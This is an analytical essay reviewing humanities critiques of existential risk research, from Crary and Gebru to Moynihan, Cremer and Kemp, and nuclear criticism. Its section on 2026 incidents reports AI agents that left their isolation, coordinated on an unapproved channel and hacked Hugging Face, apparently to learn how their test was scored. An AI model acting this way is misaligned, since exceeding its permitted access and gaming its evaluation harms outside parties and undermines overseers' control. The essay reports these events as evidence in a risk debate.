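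Such spending could increase the danger. In 2017 Open Philanthropy, a foundation close to effective altruism, gave OpenAI $30 million in the hope of reducing risks from AI. If the grant mainly helped OpenAI build powerful systems sooner, it may have increased those risks. Researchers who depend on the same foundation for money have little incentive to investigate whether it did.

Crary wants measures to keep private money out of journalism, politics and education. A more modest step would be for funders with no stake in AI to pay for some of the research, especially on questions that technology investors would prefer to avoid.

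### Longtermism as cover for AI companies

Crary, a philosopher at the New School for Social Research in New York, thinks the problem is more fundamental than funding. She calls longtermism the main "ideological instrument" that AI companies use to present themselves as benefactors. If artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine with human-level ability in all or most domains, could lead to trillions of happy lives, building it looks like philanthropy, and invasions of privacy, biased algorithms, exploited workers and enormous energy use look trivial by comparison. She quotes Musk as saying of his businesses, "They are philanthropy."

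She also disputes the usual history, in which effective altruists began with global poverty and later turned to the future. In her account, longtermism came first. Bostrom joined a transhumanist mailing list as a graduate student, and Ord was collaborating with him by 2006, three years before Ord and MacAskill founded their first charity. This shows who knew whom, but the ideas also have sources unconnected to Silicon Valley. Hans Jonas made human survival a basic duty in 1979, and Parfit published his comparison of nuclear wars in 1984.

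The texts also offer poor support for the companies that admire them. Crary reports that Musk shared "Astronomical Waste" as "likely the most important paper ever written". But Bostrom argues there for accepting very long delays in exchange for safety, which does not justify trying to win a race to build AGI. Companies can still use a doctrine they have misread, so Crary's charge is fair about how executives talk about longtermism, but less fair about what the philosophers recommend.

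Crary's earlier essay, *The toxic ideology of longtermism*, attacks longtermists' method of comparing amounts of wellbeing from an impartial "point of view of the universe". She argues that nobody can recognise an injustice from that viewpoint, because doing so takes knowledge of its history and of the institutions that sustain it. The New Republic's *The Heavy Price of Longtermism* quotes her description of effective altruism as "perpetuating the institutions that reliably produce the ills they address". Effective altruists reply that they could assess social movements too. Crary says their method makes this impossible, but that claim is too strong. An economist can study who caused a famine and then compare policies by how many people each would feed. The comparison leaves out the redress the victims deserve, but it does not prevent the economist from identifying who was responsible.

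Crary makes a better point about Ord's treatment of climate change. He thinks it is more likely to contribute to extinction indirectly, by destabilising politics, than to cause it directly. Crary asks why that should make it less urgent. She suspects that longtermists prefer to work on AI because they think they can handle it with the tools they already have, whereas serious climate action would require social changes their donors would dislike.

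Crary also says that longtermist calculations could justify almost any means, including the deaths of millions. A 2022 Salon essay, written after the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed, likewise warns that longtermism could "justify" acts far worse than fraud. FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had been one of the movement's largest donors. But the essay distinguishes radical longtermism from the moderate kind that MacAskill defends in *What We Owe the Future*. On the moderate view, the long-run future is one important priority among others, so someone who holds it need not accept sacrificing people for that future.

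The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and Émile P. Torres extend the charge to a family of movements they call TESCREAL, after transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Extropians and cosmists hope that people will expand into space and become posthuman, singularitarians expect machines to exceed human intelligence and transform the world, and rationalists try to improve how people reason. Gebru and Torres trace these movements to twentieth-century eugenics and argue that they drive the race to build AGI. The movements share members, donors and hopes, but many effective altruists donate to fight malaria and have no wish to become posthuman. A belief with disreputable origins may also still be true.

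Gebru and Torres also make an argument that does not depend on intellectual ancestry, and a longtermist worried about AI could agree with every step of it. Engineers normally state what a product is for and then test whether it does that job safely. Nobody can do this for a system that is supposed to do everything, because there is no complete list of uses to test. Gebru and Torres recommend building systems with a defined purpose instead.

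Grba's paper makes a similar but broader critique. He argues that engineers take their goals from science fiction, that the expected "singularity" resembles a religious promise, and that companies profit from both. He notes that one can often replace "superintelligence" with "deity" in such stories without changing their meaning. But this does not show that the danger is unreal, since rewording a warning about an asteroid in the same way would not make the asteroid less dangerous.

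His paper surveys other people's writing and contains no new data, and parts of it are unreliable. He calls Buterin a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, though Buterin was a donor, and his sources for the passage include the user-edited website RationalWiki. He also says that Bostrom never explains how superintelligence would emerge, although *Superintelligence* has a chapter on possible routes to it.

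Grba's most testable claim is that AI companies talk about existential danger to win privileges. The companies argue that only prominent developers with strong internal controls should receive a licence to build AGI, which would protect them from competitors. If fear simply served the industry, companies should welcome laws based on it. In 2024 California's legislature passed a bill, co-sponsored by a group devoted to existential risk from AI, that would have required developers of the largest models to guard against catastrophic harm. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, Anthropic gave it cautious support after amendments, and the governor vetoed it.

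Crary herself says that since Donald Trump returned to office, AI leaders have moved from warning about AI to unqualified enthusiasm. If both the warnings and the enthusiasm serve the industry, neither is evidence about whether AI is dangerous.

### The 2026 incidents

Some critics treat the danger as imaginary. Grba calls speculation about AI "utterly frivolous but not harmless", and Crary, speaking in April 2026, referred to "a theoretical rogue AGI". That July, during a test of their hacking ability, OpenAI's AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks by themselves) broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

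METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, published an independent investigation in August. It found that about 1,200 agents meant to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unapproved board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. METR thought the main aim seemed to be finding out how the test was scored. In the same month as the attack, Anadolu Agency reported Anthropic's disclosure that its models had breached three organisations during incorrectly set up tests.

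These were real losses of control. The evidence also does not depend on researchers funded by a longtermist donor, since Hugging Face itself disclosed the attack and had no incentive to publicize a weakness in its security.

The incidents also weaken two arguments for dismissing the danger. Crary doubts that language models will become agents, because agency involves stepping back from an impulse and asking whether one should act on it. But a program can break into a computer without agency in that sense. Grba sees no reason why software built to pursue a fixed goal would adopt domination as its purpose. Bostrom's argument in *Superintelligence* requires only that a system with almost any goal could pursue it more effectively by gaining resources and avoiding interference. On METR's reading, agents attacked an outside company as a means of understanding a scoring system.

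None of this shows that AI will cause human extinction. To do that, AI systems would also have to evade determined efforts to stop them, keep themselves running without human help, and have some way of killing everyone. The Hugging Face attack is evidence about an earlier step. Suppose that before July someone put the chance of agents escaping their limits and cooperating in an attack at 20 per cent, and the chance of everything else that extinction would require at one in a thousand.

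0.2 × 0.001 = 0.0002, or one in 5,000

Once the first step has happened, its probability is 1, and the total rises fivefold to one in a thousand. But the estimate still depends almost entirely on a number that the incident did not measure.

"Pacing the Frontier", an open letter published in July, is weaker evidence than the METR report. Signatures can show that people are worried, and they matter more when the signatories would lose money by slowing down, but they cannot show how likely a catastrophe is. Critics who suspect the companies' motives should judge such appeals by whether they would give outsiders the power to inspect a system and stop its developers.

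The attack supports Grba's complaint that companies do most of their advanced work in secret, so nobody outside can check it while it is under way. According to OpenAI's technical report, the attack ran from 11 to 13 July, and the company did not identify its agents as the likely attackers until 20 July, four days after Hugging Face had made the break-in public.

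## What historians, lawyers and philosophers have done inside risk research

Some humanities scholars have tried to change existential risk research by taking part in it. They have written its history, revised its categories and proposed new ways to estimate risks. Philosophers also founded or co-founded the field's two best-known university institutes.

### Two institutes

Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005, and it was housed in the Faculty of Philosophy. James Martin, a wealthy author of books on computing, provided its first funding. Sandberg (2024) says in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* that it brought together people from fields such as philosophy, computer science, mathematics and economics. In its early years it had only three salaried researchers besides the director, and they worked mainly on the ethics of human enhancement. Artificial intelligence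 became a central subject after Bostrom began a book on existential risk in 2009. The book's chapter on AI outgrew the rest and became *Superintelligence*.

Critics worry that private donors steer the field, but Sandberg describes pressure from academic funders too. These funders preferred subjects that had a track record and clearly belonged to a discipline, so the institute's staff sometimes studied less relevant topics "just to pay the bills". Private gifts can relieve that pressure, though they may bring others.

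Ough, in *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, calls the institute one of the "quirkiest and most ambitious academic institutes in the world". It closed on 16 April 2024. 404 Media's *Institute That Pioneered AI Existential Risk Research Shuts Down* quotes a farewell statement in which the institute blamed "increasing administrative headwinds" within the faculty. According to the statement, the faculty froze the institute's fundraising and hiring from 2020 and decided in late 2023 not to renew the remaining contracts. This is only the institute's account, but it doesn't mention a dispute over ideas, so the closure is poor evidence that Oxford's philosophers had come to agree with the critics.

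The philosopher Huw Price, the astronomer Martin Rees and Jaan Tallinn founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge in 2012. In 2023 the university made it part of a new Institute for Technology and Humanity, and Matthew Connelly, a historian from Columbia, became the centre's director. Connelly had written a history of the twentieth-century campaign to control world population, in which fear of a global disaster helped to justify forced sterilisation. Someone who knows that history would be unlikely to list "dysgenic pressures" as one more hazard, as Bostrom did in 2002.

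### Moynihan's history of human extinction

Thomas Moynihan, who first studied English, worked with the Oxford institute and wrote *X-Risk* (2020), a history of the idea that humanity could die out. Hear This Idea's *Thomas Moynihan on the History of Existential Risk* describes his impatience with a "suspicious" style of criticism, associated with Jacques Derrida and Michel Foucault, in which scholars use history to discredit current beliefs. He turned to history to look for ideas that had clearly improved, and chose human extinction as his example.

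Moynihan thinks the stories many cultures have told about the end of the world are not about human extinction. In his words, "Where apocalypse secures a sense of an ending, extinction anticipates the ending of sense." In a religious apocalypse, God ends the world for a reason, judges everyone, and usually lets some of them live on elsewhere. Human extinction would have no purpose and involve no judgement, and the rest of the universe would carry on.

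Moynihan dates serious thought about extinction to the eighteenth century, because people first had to give up several beliefs that made extinction seem impossible or unimportant. Aristotle held that people had developed the arts and sciences, lost them and developed them again infinitely many times, so nothing valuable could disappear for good. After astronomers showed that the Earth was one planet among many, educated people commonly assumed that the other planets had inhabitants too, in which case losing the people on Earth might not matter much. Kant was ready to bet everything he owned that at least one of the visible planets had inhabitants.

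The naturalist John Ray saw that some fossils matched no known animal, but he supposed the species were still alive in places nobody had explored. Naturalists eventually accepted that species die out, and mathematicians learned to assign probabilities to events that had never happened. By the 1770s people were calculating the odds that a comet would hit the Earth. But many Victorians still expected evolution to replace humanity with something better. Moynihan says extinction became a policy matter only with nuclear weapons.

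Moynihan's distinction between apocalypse and extinction is useful, but he goes too far when he says that the religious idea has no relation to the modern one. The modern idea can differ from the religious one and still descend from it. His own history includes the Russian cosmists, who combined plans for space travel with Orthodox theology and hoped to raise the dead. It also includes Jean-Baptiste de Grainville's 1805 novel about the last man on Earth. Grainville was a former priest, and in his story God sends Adam to visit the last man. Moynihan's evidence is also mostly European, so it cannot show that nobody elsewhere had thought of extinction earlier.

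Moynihan believes this history should affect what people do now. People correct their moral mistakes over generations, so the living probably do not yet know everything worth protecting. He concludes that "keeping history going" should come first, because it lets later people discover causes that nobody can yet imagine. He also argues that every other duty depends on there being someone who can recognise a duty.

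Like Jonas's imperative, this argument does not depend on an estimate of how many people will live. It also gives a reason to protect particular peoples, though Moynihan does not develop it. If humanity learns by correcting itself, destroying a people removes some of those who might have noticed everyone else's errors. But the argument does not establish how much a government should spend on survival when people are hungry now.

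Moynihan also hopes that a long history will show that concern about extinction is more than a fad. It can, but neither that history nor the eugenic ancestry that Gebru and Torres trace can show whether the concern is justified. His examples of past bias are more useful to researchers. Geologists' faith in slow and steady change, for instance, made them reluctant to accept that sudden catastrophes had happened. Someone estimating a risk today could ask which comfortable assumption is biasing the estimate in a similar way. So far, though, Moynihan has changed how researchers explain their subject more than how they study it.

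### "Boring apocalypses"

Lawyers have come closer to changing the method. In "Governing Boring Apocalypses" (2018), the legal scholars Hin-Yan Liu, Kristian Lauta and Matthijs Maas complained that researchers concentrated on spectacular hazards and so considered too few ways of preventing a disaster. They wanted vulnerability and exposure to receive as much attention as hazards, as they do in the field's most recent wave. On this view, a combination of ordinary failures could be as dangerous as an asteroid.

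A modest eruption in Iceland in April 2010 shows how hazard, exposure and vulnerability differ. It grounded most flights in northern Europe for about six days. The hazard was a cloud of ash, and the exposure came from the wind, which carried the ash into some of the busiest airspace in the world. Part of the vulnerability came from international guidance that pilots should avoid all ash, however thin. Nobody could stop the eruption, but within a week regulators had replaced that rule with limits based on how much ash an engine could tolerate, and flights resumed.

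Liu, Lauta and Maas also warned that removing hazards can leave people more vulnerable, a problem flood engineers know well. A levee keeps out ordinary floods, so people build houses behind it, and the rare flood that overtops it does far more damage than it would have without the levee.

The lawyers took the three-part division from disaster studies, where it was already standard, and used it to sort threats to humanity as a whole. *Democratising Risk* reports that the lawyers' article had 24 citations by May 2021, while Bostrom's papers of 2002 and 2013 had 1,046 between them. The comparison exaggerates the gap because Bostrom's papers had been in print much longer. His papers averaged about 39 citations each per year since publication and theirs averaged about 8, a ratio of about five to one instead of 44 to one.

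In 2021 Lara Mani of the Cambridge centre and two colleagues took a similar approach. They looked for places where shipping lanes, undersea cables and other vital systems cluster near volcanoes capable of moderate eruptions, and identified seven. Ranking volcanoes only by the size of their largest possible eruption would have missed these places. This was a change of method, because the researchers collected different data and found different dangers, though it came more from disaster studies than from law.

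A drawback of this approach is that almost any weakness in a society could contribute to a catastrophe, so a list of vulnerabilities has no obvious end. Researchers still have to estimate how much each one adds to the danger, which brings back the problem of finding reliable probabilities.

### Cremer and Kemp on separating ethics from risk

Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp wrote *Democratising Risk* in 2021, when Cremer was at the Oxford institute and Kemp at the Cambridge centre. They criticise the "techno-utopian approach", their name for the combination of transhumanism, total utilitarianism and a strong form of longtermism. In their account, this approach gives people an overwhelming duty to prevent an existential catastrophe, even by exceptional means.

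Cremer and Kemp describe this as an ideal type, meaning that few texts contain all of it but the best-known ones share much of it. They think few people hold these beliefs. In a survey of philosophers, 23.6 per cent favoured consequentialism, the family of theories to which total utilitarianism belongs. In the World Transhumanist Association's 2007 survey of its members, 90 per cent of the 760 respondents were men. Cremer and Kemp accept that an unpopular belief can be true, but they worry that a small group may take risks on behalf of everyone based on values that most people would reject.

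Cremer and Kemp argue that Ord's advice that humanity should make itself safe first and reflect on its potential afterwards is circular. He defines an existential risk as a threat to that potential, so people would have to know what it is before they could tell whether they were safe. Ord can answer that extinction closes off every future, which people can see without a theory of potential. Cremer and Kemp agree about extinction but think this answer fails for outcomes that leave survivors, such as a permanent return to life without farming. Ord counts that outcome as a catastrophe, but someone who cares more about freedom or equality might not.

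Their remedy is to divide the subject into four.

| Area of study | Main question |
|---|---|
| Extinction ethics | How bad would human extinction be, and why? |
| Existential ethics | Which kinds of society and future are worth having? |
| Catastrophic risk | What could cause a global catastrophe, and how likely is it? |
| Extinction risk | What could make human extinction more likely? |

How likely a pandemic is to kill everyone does not depend on how bad that would be. If researchers kept these two questions separate, a total utilitarian and someone who cares only about living people could check the same estimate and then disagree about what to do. Journalists would also be less likely to mistake Ord's one-in-six figure for a chance of extinction, as Woods did.

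The separation can never be complete, as they admit, because deciding how many deaths make a catastrophe, for example, is partly a moral decision. But researchers can still act on the proposal. Kemp did so in *Climate Endgame*, published the following year, in which he and his colleagues defined extinction risk as the probability of human extinction within a given period. A reader can use that definition without deciding what humanity's potential is.

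In a 2022 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a website where members of that movement discuss research, the blogger Scott Alexander pointed out that people need no theory about the far future to fear a disaster that could kill them and everyone they know within decades. He was not replying to Cremer and Kemp, but his point suggests that the techno-utopian approach is less important than they suppose, because there would still be reason to do much of the field's work if everyone rejected the three beliefs.

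The objection succeeds for dangers that are both near and fairly likely. It does not support counting a comfortable plateau as a disaster, or spending heavily on a one-in-a-billion risk. It is also a reason to adopt Cremer and Kemp's division, since Alexander's case depends on the probability of extinction and on hardly any ethical theory.

### Response risk and democratic judgement

Cremer and Kemp also want researchers to include response risk in their estimates. Their example is spraying particles into the upper atmosphere to reflect sunlight. The particles would cool the planet only while somebody kept replacing them. If a war or a solar storm stopped the flights for long enough, the warming they had masked would arrive quickly. The danger comes from the spraying combined with the amount of warming it masks and the chance of an interruption, so a researcher who studied only the spraying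 would call it fairly safe.

This part of their argument can change an estimate, because it adds a term for responses to risk that the analyst would otherwise leave out. The United Nations' climate panel already includes responses in its account of risk, but they apply the idea to the field's own recommendations. They mainly criticize Bostrom's plan for worldwide surveillance.

Cremer and Kemp also discuss emergency powers. In the United States, fear of a sudden nuclear attack led to a system in which the president alone can order a launch. They cite a study of natural disasters which found that more people died where governments used more emergency provisions, even after allowing for severity. The powers may not have caused the additional deaths, since badly run governments might both rely on such powers and handle disasters poorly.

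They would also consider banning dangerous technologies, whereas Bostrom prefers to slow them down and speed up safer ones. Their example of a successful ban is the 1976 treaty against using the weather as a weapon. But the United States had gained little from seeding clouds over Vietnam, so it had little to give up. The treaty shows that governments can abandon a disappointing weapon, but it is weaker evidence that they would abandon a profitable technology.

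Their main recommendation is that ordinary citizens should judge the field's proposals, for instance in assemblies whose members hear evidence and deliberate before voting. They support this partly with a result by Lu Hong and Scott Page, who showed that a varied group of problem-solvers can do better than a group of the individually best ones. But everyone in Hong and Page's model agrees on what counts as a better answer, and they differ only in how they search for it. The result therefore supports bringing historians and engineers into one team, but it does not show that people with different values will reach a better decision about which risks to take.

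Cremer and Kemp also see democracy as a safeguard, since voters are unlikely to accept a plan that could kill them. The safeguard is weaker when the victims live in other countries. In a 2015 survey experiment by the political scientists Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino, more than half of the American respondents approved of a nuclear strike that would kill 100,000 Iranian civilians to save 20,000 American soldiers. An assembly drawn from many countries would address this problem better than a national one, but people not yet born would still have no vote.

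### Writers and underwriters

*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes a defined role for storytelling in estimating risk, because nobody can assign a probability to a disaster that nobody has thought of. The argument draws on a history of American drug regulation by Daniel Carpenter, a scholar of government at Harvard. Statisticians could count the harm that drugs do only after doctors had spent more than a century developing shared names, tests and reporting systems for it. Much of that descriptive work still has to be done for advanced AI.

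Carpenter and colleagues sort disasters into those that have happened, those that people have imagined, and those that "God alone knows". Their procedure runs in rounds and is meant to move disasters from the third group into the second before they happen.

1. A team writes a detailed account of one catastrophe, with its setting, the people and machines involved, and what each of them does.
2. Insurance underwriters, who did not write the story, estimate how likely it is over a given period and how much it would cost.
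3. Meanwhile the underwriters update their figures for disasters that have really happened.
4. The organisers combine the real and imagined disasters into a single estimate for decision-makers.
5. They publish the story and the estimate, and the next round begins.

A useful story should contain at least one point where somebody could have prevented the loss by acting differently. Historians reason this way when they ask whether a war was avoidable. In the Texas freeze of February 2021, power companies cut electricity to some gas facilities, which then could not supply fuel to power stations. A writer who had put that loop into a story beforehand would have given officials something specific to fix.

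The following figures are invented. An analyst is estimating the yearly cost of AI-related disasters in one country and thinks of the first two.

| Scenario | Chance in a year | Loss if it happens | Expected yearly loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment system fails (has happened) | 10% | $2 billion | $200 million |
| Water supply is contaminated (imagined) | 1% | $10 billion | $100 million |
| Power grid fails in midwinter (omitted) | 1% | $50 billion | $500 million |

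Without the third scenario the expected loss is $300 million a year, and with it the figure is $800 million. Carpenter and colleagues allow for the possibility that an analyst who does not speculate systematically will still think of some disasters. If the chance of thinking of the grid failure is 20 per cent, the average shortfall is

(1 − 0.2) × 0.01 × $50 billion = $400 million

The omission matters a great deal, but so does the underwriters' guess at the chance of a grid failure. If they put it at one in a thousand, the third scenario adds only $50 million.

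Nobody has yet shown that the procedure improves an estimate. Carpenter and colleagues have modelled it mathematically but do not report a trial. They measure the analyst's error against the procedure's own estimate, not against the true risk. Their result therefore shows that leaving out a possible loss gives a smaller total, which follows from the arithmetic. They also assume that the underwriters' errors about losses average out to zero, which a trial would have to test.

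The nearest precedent is an exercise that the United States government runs for terrorism insurance. The government gave insurers a scenario in which a car bomb scattered radioactive material from a named street corner in Atlanta, specifying the date, time and wind speed. It asked them to estimate their likely losses, but not how likely the attack was. Insurers have therefore practised estimating losses, which is the easier half of the task because they know what buildings and medical treatment cost.

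Separating the writers from the underwriters is meant to keep a frightening story from inflating the estimate. Added detail could still mislead the underwriters, even though they may well be more sceptical than the writers. It misled the professional forecasters in Tversky and Kahneman's 1982 experiment, who were also experts. The underwriters also have to treat each story as an example of a wider class, such as all radiological attacks on cities, because a bomb at one particular corner at eleven o'clock on one particular morning has almost no chance of happening. Unless they agree on the boundaries of each class, they may count the same disaster twice.

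Publishing the stories could create a response risk. Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge that malicious people might learn from them, and that an AI system with harmful goals might choose an attack that its overseers had not imagined. They suggest keeping some stories private, though this would make it harder for outsiders to check them.

They say the best way to find out whether the idea is useless is to try it. An insurer could run part of a trial cheaply. It could choose a set of events that might happen within a year, give half of its underwriters a full story about each one and the other half a one-sentence description, and see at the end of the year which group's probabilities were more accurate.

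## Whether the humanities should help to assess risks or keep their distance

Moynihan, Cremer and Kemp joined existential risk research in the hope of improving it. Other humanities scholars think the humanities should stay out of the field. Some of them reject its aim, some would use its estimates but want to remain free to attack them, and some want to study catastrophe by their own methods. These scholars all disagree about what to do if the dangers are real but the field's assumptions are wrong.

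### Refusing to make survival the goal

Claire Colebrook goes furthest. Her objection to valuing people for their intelligence is part of a wider refusal to put survival above everything else, which Schuster and Woods discuss in *The Existential Roots of Existential Risk*. They quote her complaint that Bostrom's theory follows "a logic of appropriation, extension, survival, and calculus". In her more recent work, they say, she criticises anyone who campaigns for indefinite survival, whether humanist, posthumanist or transhumanist. She even distrusts the existentialists' appeal to care. Heidegger thought that humans have a world to care about, animals are poor in world and stones have none, so someone who defends care may still be ranking beings. In her view, only a perspective from outside humanism, with no longing for salvation, can escape the drive to persist at any cost.

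The refusal makes most sense when the aim is survival by any means. If nothing matters more than survival, no cruelty is ruled out in advance, and a government could defend a massacre as a precaution. Few people live by such a rule. Someone who needs a kidney may badly want to live and still refuse to kill a neighbour for one, but will accept one from a willing donor. Rejecting survival by any means is therefore different from rejecting survival as a goal, and Colebrook needs a further argument to get from the first to the second.

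Schuster and Woods share much of Colebrook's hostility to Bostrom, but they reply that nobody can avoid calculation altogether. They think her own writing still weighs some things against others and is meant to last. They add that anyone who wants durable institutions of justice has to work out what people owe one another. So they keep calculation in the study of existential risks, even as they criticise the field's models.

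The count of deaths from Hurricane Maria in Puerto Rico shows what this critical use can achieve. For months after the storm struck in September 2017, the official toll was 64. Researchers at George Washington University compared deaths in the six months after the storm with the number expected without a hurricane, and estimated that 2,975 more people had died than expected. They also found that the risk of death was highest in the poorest municipalities. People who wanted to show that the government had neglected the poor needed this calculation, which came from a statistical model. Critics of models therefore have to say which model is wrong and why.

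The reply weakens Colebrook's argument less than it seems to. She can admit that she counts things, as everyone does, and still deny that calculation and survival should govern everything else. Schuster and Woods don't claim that calculation and survival should, but they disagree with her about whether survival can be one aim among several.

### A separate practice

In *Anti-Apocalyptic Methods for Apocalypse Studies*, an essay for Heidelberg University's centre for apocalyptic studies (CAPAS), Schuster argues that scholars should think about the apocalypse "without thinking apocalyptically". He describes apocalyptic thinkers as people who expect a spectacular disaster, hope for a technological rescue and may accept undemocratic ways of achieving that rescue. His alternative methods include consultation, consent, dialogue, critique and speculation. He thinks people who study a danger should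 already be practising the kind of cooperation they want the world to adopt.

In the interview with The Good Robot, Schuster and Woods explain a related distinction between "ecological content" and "ecological form". Content means things such as solar panels, bicycles, parks and robots. Form means how people treat one another when they use those things, including whether they ask for consent. Two wind farms with identical turbines can differ in form. In 2021 Norway's Supreme Court ruled that the licences for wind farms already running on the Fosen peninsula violated the rights of Sámi reindeer herders, whose winter pastures the turbines occupied.

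Schuster says that Bostrom was right to call for urgent study of these dangers, and he wants the humanities and sciences to collaborate. The separation he proposes is one of method. But he also predicts that giving people the time and means to participate "will make the world safer", which is itself a claim about risk. Testing it would require comparing dangers with and without participation.

The sociologist Brian Wynne found some evidence for the claim in the Cumbrian hills of north-west England. In 1986 rain brought down radioactive caesium from the Chernobyl accident, and the government banned the sale of contaminated sheep, initially for three weeks. Scientists expected the caesium to bind to the soil, as it does in lowland clay, but in the acid peat of the hills it kept passing into the grass. The last restrictions did not end until 2012. Farmers warned that hill sheep would waste away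 in pens, but the scientists fenced some into small plots for an experiment, which they later had to abandon. Consulting the farmers properly would have improved the science.

Those farmers had spent their lives with the animals and the land in question. Nobody has comparable experience of a virus that doesn't exist yet. Consultation can still show whether people are willing to accept a laboratory near their homes, but they are a tiny fraction of the people an escaped virus could reach.

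The main argument for joining the researchers is that a colleague can change the categories behind an estimate before it is calculated, as Kemp did when he kept the probability of extinction separate from any theory of humanity's potential. An outside critic usually sees the estimate only after others have chosen the categories and done the sums. But a colleague also has to accept deadlines and a shared research question, and may stop noticing that the question is a poor one.

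### What literary critics claimed to know about nuclear war

Literary scholars faced this choice in the 1980s. In April 1984 the journal *Diacritics* helped to organise a colloquium on "nuclear criticism" at Cornell University. One speaker was Jacques Derrida, the French philosopher who founded deconstruction, a way of reading that looks for the points where a text undermines its own assumptions. In his lecture, *No apocalypse, not now*, Derrida (1984) claimed that people who study texts were competent to discuss nuclear war.

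*Risk Criticism* (Wallace, 2016) distinguishes a weaker and a stronger version of Derrida's argument about nuclear war. In the weaker version, no total nuclear war had ever taken place, so generals and physicists were working from speculative stories about the future, and literary critics know how to analyse stories. Derrida called such a war "fabulously textual" for this reason. In the stronger version, nuclear war resembles literature. A novel need not refer to anything outside the world of texts, and a total war would destroy that world, including its libraries. Derrida therefore thought that all literature was in some sense about nuclear war, even books written before the bomb.

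We can learn something about literature from the stronger version, but nobody could use it to make a war less likely. The weaker version doesn't account for how much physical scientists knew. In December 1983, four months before the colloquium, five American researchers had published calculations suggesting that smoke from burning cities could darken the sky and freeze crops far from any explosion. Other researchers soon lowered the estimate of cooling using better models. Scholars trained only in reading could not have made the original estimate or corrected it.

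Derrida's claim is much more plausible about deterrence, which works only if each side holds certain beliefs about what the other would do. In November 1983 NATO rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer, and some Soviet officials seem to have feared that it was cover for a real attack. Historians still disagree about how serious the scare was. Officials in Moscow had to interpret the exercise because they couldn't have established what it meant by any physical measurement, and a mistaken interpretation could have been fatal.

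Wallace also argues that the nuclear critics, by insisting that nuclear war existed only in texts, "to some extent colluded" in ignoring the people whom nuclear weapons had already harmed. Derrida said that the bombs dropped on Hiroshima and Nagasaki had ended a conventional war, not started a nuclear one. After 1945, governments exploded hundreds more bombs in tests. In 1954, fallout from an American test at Bikini Atoll burned the skin of people on Rongelap, more than 100 miles away. Although the nuclear critics stood outside the defence establishment, they accepted its view that nuclear war lay in the future.

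Most of the critics who had treated the bomb as the central fact of modern literature changed subject when the Cold War ended. Wallace tells of Daniel Zins, whose workshop on environmental security prompted a colleague to exclaim, "there's another one!", meaning another scholar who had turned from nuclear weapons to the environment. In 1992 the editor of a newsletter on nuclear literature announced in its last issue that it was "time to move on". This is a warning to scholars who follow public alarm, though researchers who depend on donors have a similar problem.

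### Beck's risk society and the dependence on experts

Wallace wants to reuse the worthwhile parts of nuclear criticism. She starts from January 2007, when the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* moved its Doomsday Clock, a symbol of how close humanity is to destroying itself, to five minutes to midnight. The editors cited climate change as one reason and announced a "second nuclear age". Wallace proposes a "risk criticism" for this age, in which scholars would read the texts and images that surround climate change, biotechnology, plastics and nuclear waste.

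Her main guide is the German sociologist Ulrich Beck, who published *Risk Society* in 1986. Beck argued that industrial societies had begun to face dangers produced by their own successes, such as the hole in the ozone layer. Science detects these dangers but also helped to cause them, and its assurances keep changing. A chemical that experts call safe this year may turn out to cause cancer. Beck also thought that such dangers have no public existence until somebody represents them, and that without images, symbols and mass media "risks are nothing at all". He considered the dangers real, but people can't see radiation or taste most pesticides, so what they fear depends on what others show them.

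Wallace gives the example of a Soviet documentary about the response to Chernobyl. The film-makers meant to praise the authorities, but their footage was full of small pops and scratches. They thought the film stock was faulty until they realised that radiation had passed through the camera and marked the film. A critic can contrast the heroic story with the damage to the film, but only because somebody knew what radiation does to film.

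Wallace acknowledges this dependence. No expert had ever seen a total nuclear war, whereas the poison in a river can be measured, often with instruments that belong to the institutions responsible for it. Laypeople and literary critics then have to wait for those institutions to tell them whether they are already ill. The claim to competence that she builds on Beck is therefore weaker than Derrida's. Scholars can show how an institution presents a danger and whom it leaves out, but they need technical allies to find out how large the danger is.

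Wallace is wary of helping officials to calm the public. After the Fukushima accident of 2011, the psychologist Paul Slovic wrote that people misjudged the danger of radiation and that governments should prepare and test their messages before the next emergency. The sociologist Charles Perrow concluded that some complex systems are too dangerous to exist. Wallace reads Perrow as worried about the public, and Slovic as worried about officials who might look unprepared.

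This is unfair to Slovic. More than 2,000 people in Fukushima Prefecture died from causes connected with the evacuation and its aftermath, many of them old people whom rescuers had moved out of hospitals and care homes. The Japanese government has attributed one death to radiation. Fear of radiation can lead to the deaths of people who would have been safer staying where they were, so a scholar who helps to explain the danger accurately does more than protect officials.

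### Climate research and the offer to communicate

Climate scientists have often invited humanities scholars to help with communication. The scientists establish the facts, and writers, artists and historians then find moving ways to tell the public. The geographer Mike Hulme wanted a fuller partnership, and argued in his 2011 article "Meet the Humanities" that climate science should draw on what humanities scholars know about the meanings people give to climate. In 2014, Noel Castree and some twenty co-authors, including Wynne and Deborah Bird Rose, complained that calls for useful and integrated research on the environment reflected a narrow view of the social sciences and almost ignored the humanities. They wanted scholars to produce several pictures of the Earth's present and future, based on different human values.

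Hulme also criticized what he called climate reductionism, in which a researcher predicts how the climate will change, holds everything else about society constant, and presents the result as a forecast of human life. Better communication would only spread this mistake. Two heatwaves in France show how large the error can be. About 15,000 people died in the heatwave of August 2003. French epidemiologists later used the previous relationship between heat and deaths to calculate that the heatwave of July 2006 should have killed about 6,400. The actual number was about 2,000, so a forecast based only on temperature would have been about three times too high. Between the two heatwaves, the government had introduced a warning system and people had become more careful.

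Epidemiologists discovered this, not historians, so the example doesn't prove that climate science needs the humanities. But it does show that forecasters also have to predict how people will respond, which historians study. Historians can also supply data. Researchers have reconstructed spring temperatures in Kyoto back to the ninth century from diaries and chronicles that recorded when the cherry trees flowered. Reading those records correctly takes knowledge of old calendars and court language.

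One practical weakness of the proposal for several pictures of the future is that an official who receives five of them, with no way to compare them, may simply choose the most convenient. Castree and his co-authors could reply that convenience also shapes the choice of a single picture, since somebody picked its assumptions, and that a second picture at least exposes that choice. For existential risk research, this suggests involving historians while researchers are deciding which outcomes count as catastrophes, because historians who join after the risks have been calculated can do little more than improve the writing.

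### Whose consent a volcano needs

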